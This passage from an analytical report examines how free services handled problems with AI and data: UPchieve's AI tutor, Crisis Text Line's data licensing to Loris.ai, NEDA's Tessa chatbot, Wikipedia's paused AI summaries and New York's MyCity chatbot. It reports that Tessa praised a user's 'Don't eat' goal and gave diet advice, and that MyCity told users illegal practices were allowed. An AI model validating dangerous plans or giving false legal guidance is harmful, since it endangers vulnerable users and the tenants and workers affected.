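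The tutor's "overwhelmingly positive" manner may have made it less popular. UPchieve's founder, Aly Murray, said that students disliked this manner, and that their mood worsened during sessions when a tutor's mood, human or AI, was very different from their own. A provider therefore won't always attract more users by making its assistant more cheerful, although being cheerful is different from agreeing with a student's mistakes.

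UPchieve could drop its AI tutor without losing much because most of its students already preferred people. Khan Academy had no pool of human tutors to replace Khanmigo, and it had sold Khanmigo to school districts. These differences could have led the two nonprofits to different decisions even if they cared equally about learning.

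## Case reports from charities, Wikipedia and a city government

UPchieve dropped its AI tutor with little fuss. Outsiders learn much more about a free service's decisions when they cause a public row, because staff talk to reporters and managers have to explain themselves. Four such cases involve a crisis line, an eating-disorder charity, Wikipedia and the City of New York. None of these services charged users, but each provider faced other pressures, such as the need to raise money, avoid lawsuits, keep readers or protect a mayor's reputation.

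Only two of the four organizations offered a chatbot, but the other two cases are still relevant to free assistants. Crisis Text Line, whose counselors are people, made a decision about using people's conversations to develop AI. Wikipedia, a free site, made one about its plan to add AI-written summaries to its articles.

### How Crisis Text Line came to share conversations

The American nonprofit Crisis Text Line has offered free support by text message since 2013. Trained volunteers answer, and software moves the people at greatest risk to the front of the queue. The nonprofit's money came mainly from foundations and individual donors, according to its *Financial Statements with Supplementary Information, Year Ended December 31, 2019* (2020).

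The charity once ruled out selling or licensing these conversations. Reierson (2024), in *Commentary on “Protecting User Privacy and Rights in Academic Data-Sharing Partnerships”*, quotes its promise to researchers: "no commercial use. Never ever ever." Timothy Reierson is a former volunteer who campaigns against the charity's data practices, but he cites archived pages and public records, which show that the promise had disappeared from the website by late July 2017. Loris.ai, a for-profit company, was founded that November and in January 2018 received a license to use the charity's anonymized conversations. Nancy Lublin, who cofounded the charity, was chief executive of both.

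Loris makes software that helps customer service agents deal with upset customers. The BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship* reports that in August 2021 Loris advertised that intelligence from nearly 200 million crisis line messages "sits at the core of the AI."

*Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), by founding board member danah boyd, gives the fullest explanation of the decision. She says foundation staff always want charities to find other sources of money. Large technology companies were sending people in crisis to the service while paying little or nothing toward the cost. Many groups offered to buy the data, but the board refused. The board also had strong doubts about billing insurers, partly because insurers were mainly interested in the data.

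Lublin then proposed selling companies training based on what the charity had learned from training its volunteers. The board worried that this would distract the charity from its main work, so it let her start a separate business in which the charity kept a significant stake. Some directors hoped for dividends or a profitable sale of the stake, but boyd says she voted for the plan because teaching more people to handle a crisis might reduce the need for a crisis line.

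The charity's accounts show net assets of $20.8 million at the start of 2018, enough to cover about 19 months of that year's spending, although donors may have restricted some of that money. During the year it took in $28.2 million and spent $13.3 million. It wasn't about to run out of money, so the directors were worried about future income, which is a much more common problem among charities than imminent closure.

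Crisis Text Line's accounts also show little gain from the deal. They list its stake in Loris at $53, a figure based on what the stake cost rather than what a buyer might pay. In *Response From Crisis Text Line*, Trujillo (2025), the charity's chief executive, writes that the charity never gained financially from sharing data with Loris.

### Whether the people who texted had agreed

Crisis Text Line's main defense was that it had removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifying details, and that people had accepted its terms. It sent a link to those terms in reply to each person's first message. It had also been open about Loris, whose website described the charity as a shareholder that would benefit from the company's success, according to The Hedgehog Review (2022).

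But boyd concedes that accepting terms of service "is not consent" and says she knew nobody in crisis would read them. People could text a codeword to have their data deleted, but the charity trained counselors to explain this to those who asked, and few would think to ask.

None of the critics identified anyone whom the shared data had exposed. The case for calling the arrangement exploitative therefore depends on whether people would have rejected it if they had understood it. The charity doesn't seem to have asked them. Some might have been glad that their conversations could make other people's calmer. But the charity had promised never to share data with businesses, which suggests that it expected many to object. *Crisis Text Line and Loris.ai Controversy Highlights the Complexity of Informed Consent* (Eysenbach, 2025) cites research in which people distrusted commercial uses of health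 data more than pure research. Gunther Eysenbach, who edits the journal that had published a paper on the charity's data sharing with academics, thinks the charity's biggest mistake may have been to make that promise and then change course.

The nondistribution constraint didn't prevent Crisis Text Line from licensing data to a company it partly owned.

### What ended the arrangement with Loris

The charity had a committee of outside experts on data ethics, but Eysenbach reports that its members apparently had no say on Loris. In June 2020, employees brought grave concerns about the organization to the board. Data practices were among them, but were not the main concern. The board changed the leadership, commissioned audits and froze the agreement with Loris until a new chief executive could review it in 2022.

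Reierson, who volunteered from 2020 to 2021, objected from inside the organization. In his petition, *Ask Crisis Text Line to Reform Its Data Ethics* (2021), he says managers warned him to stop or face dismissal. By his account, he lost his access within hours of trying to post a paper on the subject where volunteers and staff could read it. He says boyd told him by email that the board had already considered the issue and that his campaign could do harm.

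Politico reported on Loris on January 28, 2022. Crisis Text Line at first defended itself. Its *On Mental Health, Data, and Why Your Privacy Matters* pointed out that a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), had called the charity "a model steward of personal data." But EPIC had been discussing data for academic research and did not know about Loris when it wrote this, according to The Verge's *Crisis Text Line stops sharing conversation data with AI company*. After the report, EPIC (2022) said that commercial use of such messages crossed an ethical line, however thoroughly the charity had scrubbed them.

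On January 31, three days after the Politico report, the charity ended the agreement and asked Loris to delete the data. Crisis Text Line's *An Update on Data Privacy, Our Community and Our Service* attributes the decision to its community's concerns. It adds that Loris had not accessed any data since the beginning of 2020. If so, the data sharing had stopped before employees complained in June 2020, and the press coverage led the charity to end an agreement that was already dormant. The charity hasn't explained why the sharing stopped when it did. The publicity still mattered, because the board had left open the possibility of resuming and Loris might otherwise have kept the data it already held.

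A member of the Federal Communications Commission asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Shout, a British crisis line that uses the American charity's software, had to reassure its users that Loris had received none of their data.

The charity's finances then worsened sharply before recovering. In 2022 it took in $15.4 million and spent $34.7 million, which cut its net assets in half, according to Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements, Years Ended December 31, 2023 and 2022* (2025). The scandal may have reduced donations, but spending had also nearly doubled since 2019, so the loss doesn't show that donors punished the charity.

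Government money has since replaced much of the lost income. Crisis Text Line's *Financial Statements, Years Ended December 31, 2024 and 2023* (2025) record $22.1 million in government grants for 2024, 99% of it from one funder. That funder supplies just over half the charity's revenue, so its reporting requirements probably matter more than any private donor's.

Companies and other partners paid another $3.6 million that year under contracts that give them access to a data dashboard. In its 2022 defense, the charity said that these partners see only aggregated figures similar to those it publishes. Sharing such figures is much less intrusive than handing over conversations, but the charity still earns some money from what its users tell it.

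Contentsquare, an analytics company, agreed to buy Loris in July 2025 (Contentsquare, 2025). Trujillo says the charity had cut all ties with Loris three years earlier.

The charity's influence on other services has grown. In August 2026, Crisis Text Line (2026) announced that it had acquired Aselo, a software platform for crisis helplines around the world. A week later, Crisis Text Line (2026) joined the nonprofit Common Sense Media's project to write safety standards for AI products that young people use, including standards on self-harm and suicide.

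### Why an eating-disorder charity closed its helpline

Crisis Text Line had a reason to want more conversations, since each one added to its data, but the US National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA) had more than it could handle. NEDA's free helpline had operated for over 20 years, and nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022. It was run by five or six paid staff, two supervisors and 90 to 165 volunteers, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*.

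The number of people contacting the helpline had more than doubled since before the pandemic. More of them were suicidal, abused or in a medical emergency. The helpline couldn't respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and some people waited six to 11 days for an answer.

On March 31, 2023, NEDA told the staff it would close the helpline and eliminate their jobs. In an email to volunteers that day, managers said new duties to report abuse and self-harm had increased NEDA's legal risk and insurance premiums. Lauren Smolar, a vice president, argued that volunteers without crisis training shouldn't have that responsibility, and that people in crisis should contact 988, the national suicide and crisis line.

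Staff notified NEDA on March 27 that their vote to form a union had been certified, four days before they learned they would lose their jobs. Former workers called the closure plainly anti-union, but NEDA denied any connection, Fortune (2023) reported. The Guardian's *US eating disorder helpline takes down AI chatbot over harmful advice* (2023) reports that the union, Helpline Associates United, filed an unfair-labor complaint.

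The timing doesn't settle the dispute. Four days is very little time to plan the end of a 20-year-old service, so NEDA had probably been considering it before the vote was official. But managers may have known for some time that staff were organizing. The growth in demand and the legal risk were real and could have led to the same decision without a union. The union may also have made managers less willing to look for a way to keep the helpline.

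NEDA was more like the fixed-grant charity in the worked example, which saves money when users who are expensive to serve leave. Whatever its motives, it wasn't trying to keep people talking.

### Why Tessa was a poor replacement

Tessa, the chatbot NEDA directed people to, had a much narrower purpose than the helpline. It offered a several-week course on body image to people who might never see a therapist. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, led the team that built it with funding from NEDA. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* explains that her team wanted software to reproduce one part of a human moderator's work.

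It worked reasonably well for that purpose. In a small study, college students who used Tessa worried less about their weight and shape than a comparison group did, three and six months later. But Fitzsimmons-Craft herself said Tessa couldn't provide the listening ear that people found on the helpline.

Tessa's developers had also published its faults. When Tessa asked one user for a small healthy eating goal, the user answered, "Don't eat," and Tessa congratulated the user on the hard work. Its designers had written encouraging messages in advance, and the software failed to detect when encouragement was dangerous. A chatbot can therefore validate a harmful plan without being trained on approval or by any other method that produces sycophancy.

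On the March 31 call, NEDA's board chair told helpline staff to expect "a transition to Tessa" around June 1. Volunteers got a similar message by email. In June, after the chatbot had failed, chief executive Liz Thompson said the decisions about Tessa and the helpline were separate and that people may have conflated them. This is hard to accept because NEDA had presented Tessa in March as part of what would follow the helpline, even if managers never thought it could do everything a volunteer did.

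### How Tessa came to give weight-loss advice

In late May 2023, Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had recovered from years of disordered eating, asked NEDA's chatbot, Tessa, how it supported people with eating disorders. Tessa advised her to lose one to two pounds a week and to eat 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day than she burned. This is ordinary diet advice, but a focus on weight loss can worsen an eating disorder. NEDA took Tessa down on May 30, less than a day after Maxwell sent the organization screenshots, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023).

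NEDA blamed Cass, the company that operated Tessa as a free service. In 2022 Cass had upgraded its system with generative AI, so Tessa could write new answers instead of choosing from a fixed set. Michiel Rauws, who founded Cass, said NEDA's contract covered the change. Thompson said nobody had told NEDA about the change and that NEDA would never have approved it.

The two accounts of the contract can't both be right unless its wording was vague. Either way, NEDA was sending vulnerable people to a chatbot whose workings the charity's chief executive says she didn't understand. Other charities that build on a company's model face the same risk, because the supplier can suddenly change the assistant's behavior.

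NEDA had received an earlier warning in October 2022, when Monika Ostroff, who runs another eating-disorder organization, sent it screenshots of Tessa telling her to avoid "unhealthy" snacks. The text soon disappeared. Rauws said it came from the prewritten script, while Fitzsimmons-Craft denied that her team had written it. *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders* disputes that Tessa was ever purely rule-based, since its design included a proprietary AI algorithm. Rauws also described a second incident in early 2023, involving generative AI, and said NEDA had reported it. Thompson said she didn't know what he was referring to.

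If Rauws is right, someone at NEDA knew before the helpline closed that Tessa could give answers outside its guidelines. That would make the failure more serious than an unforeseen software error, but the public record doesn't establish that anyone knew.

The advice brought NEDA no money or data and badly damaged its reputation, so it is better described as a failure than as exploitation. The decision to close the helpline is harder to judge, because NEDA reduced its costs and legal risk by withdrawing help that people valued. Yet a charity isn't obliged to run a service forever, and an underfunded helpline with long waits can also hurt people. NEDA's weakest decision was to present Tessa as part of the solution even though its designers had clearly described its limits.

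Some users would have found Tessa useless rather than harmful. Gizmodo tested it before the withdrawal and found that it failed to respond to simple messages such as "I hate my body." A helpline volunteer got links unrelated to her questions. She asked why NEDA couldn't keep the helpline and use a chatbot to direct people to human help.

NEDA and Cass apologized. NEDA said it still offered a screening tool and a map of treatment providers and was developing new programs.

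### Why Wikipedia's editors could stop a feature

The Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, gets most of its money from small donations, which it requests in banners on the site. Unpaid volunteers write and check the articles. In June 2025 the foundation announced a two-week test of AI-written summaries at the top of some articles on mobile phones. Readers would have to opt in, and each summary would be labeled as unverified. The foundation said it wanted to help people who find long or technical articles hard to read.

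Editors objected almost immediately on the page where the foundation had announced the test. They argued that putting machine-written text above an article that people had carefully checked would damage Wikipedia's reputation for reliability. The foundation paused the test within days, admitted that it should have consulted editors better, and said it had no plans to introduce summaries without involving them. The test had not run long enough to show whether the summaries would help or mislead readers.

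The foundation sells no advertising, but it still has a reason to try such features because it depends on readers. In October 2025 it reported that human visits had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier, and attributed the fall partly to search engines and chatbots that answer questions directly. It warned that fewer visits could mean fewer volunteers and donors. But it published these figures four months after the dispute, so they don't prove that falling traffic led to the summaries.

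Both sides could argue that they were protecting Wikipedia's standing. Readers may turn to chatbots if the site is too difficult, but if it publishes AI errors, it may lose the trust that distinguishes it from chatbots.

The editors prevailed because the foundation depends on their work. The foundation controls the software and can overrule them, as it did in 2014, when it stopped administrators of the German Wikipedia from disabling a new image viewer. That caused so much resentment that in 2015 the foundation gave up the power it had used. Readers who dislike a feature can only leave, but if thousands of editors stopped working, nobody would maintain the encyclopedia.

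The foundation also has a growing source of income that doesn't depend on visits. It sells technology companies fast, reliable access to Wikipedia's content, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among its customers. This income could reduce the pressure to attract readers, but it also gives the foundation paying customers to satisfy.

### Why New York's chatbot stayed online

Mayor Eric Adams introduced New York City's MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service. Taxpayers paid for it, and it had no volunteers who could threaten to leave.

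In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling people that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, that employers could take a share of workers' tips, and that shops could refuse cash. All three are illegal in New York. Landlords and business owners who followed this advice risked penalties, but much of the harm would have fallen on tenants and workers who had never used the chatbot.

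Adams admitted that some answers were wrong but kept the assistant online. He called it a pilot and argued that the city could find and fix problems only by using the technology. The city put more prominent warnings on the page, telling people not to treat the answers as legal advice. The warnings made the service less misleading but less useful, since people used it to find out what the law required.

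Adams had promoted himself as a mayor who embraced technology, and withdrawing the chatbot would have meant admitting that a prominent project had failed. This is a plausible reason for keeping it, but it is inferred from his position, and he may have believed that his staff could fix the errors. His argument would have been stronger if the city had limited the chatbot to questions it answered reliably during the repairs.

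His successor, Zohran Mamdani, had no such attachment to the chatbot. In January 2026 he said he would end it as he looked for savings to close a large budget gap, calling it practically unusable and putting its cost at about half a million dollars. Ending it was politically easy for him, since he could save money and criticize his predecessor at the same time. Concern for reputation could therefore have helped to close the service after keeping it running under the previous mayor.

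The city didn't hide the chatbot's faults after the press exposed them, so this isn't a clear case of exploitation. But the city kept the service running for nearly two years after learning that the chatbot gave unlawful advice, and users couldn't put financial pressure on the city by canceling a subscription.

### Which checks worked when users couldn't withhold payment

People who depended on these services rarely had the information or the power to correct them. Someone texting a crisis line can't see where the conversation goes afterward, and a business owner who asks about tips may not know the answer is wrong. The people who exposed the problems had some independent knowledge. Maxwell recognized the diet advice from her own illness, Reierson had worked inside the charity, and The Markup's reporters could compare the chatbot's answers with the law.

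| Service | Earlier complaints made privately | Public criticism | Time until the provider gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crisis Text Line | Staff, June 2020; a volunteer, August 2021 | Politico, January 2022 | 3 days |
| Tessa | Another charity, October 2022 | Maxwell, May 2023 | Less than a day after she sent screenshots |
| Wikipedia summaries | None known | Editors, June 2025 | Days |
| MyCity | None known | The Markup, March 2024 | About 22 months, under a new mayor |

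Private complaints got one of Tessa's replies removed and may have contributed to the freeze on the Loris agreement. But neither Crisis Text Line nor NEDA ended the practice that drew the complaints until criticism became public. Charities and Wikipedia depend on volunteers, donors and public trust, all of which they can lose within days. A city government can wait for a scandal to pass, since most voters choose a mayor for other reasons.

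Staff also helped reporters cover the story. The public knows what NEDA's board chair said on the March 31 call because NPR obtained a recording. A smaller organization with no union, no dissatisfied volunteers and no local reporters might have made the same decisions without anyone noticing.

These checks work best on faults that a screenshot or a contract can show. A reporter has much less to publish about a tutor that praises students slightly too much, or a farm adviser that sends more reminders than farmers need.

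### What case reports can't show

All four cases became known because somebody objected, so they can't show how often free services mistreat people. Reporters are more likely to write about a suicide line that shares data than about one that keeps it private. The cases also lack a comparison with commercial services. A commercial helpline might have sold the data outright, or it might have been more careful because customers could sue.

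Motives are even harder to establish. boyd's account is unusually frank, but she wrote it days after the scandal broke, when she had an interest in showing that the board had deliberated carefully. Another director might remember more talk about money. NEDA's managers and staff lived through the same week and still disagree about why the helpline closed.

The public seldom learns of good conduct. Crisis Text Line's board once discussed automating some of its conversations, which could have saved volunteers a great deal of time. boyd says she opposed the idea outright, and the board agreed to keep people at the center of the service. She mentioned this only because the controversy over Loris had led her to explain herself.
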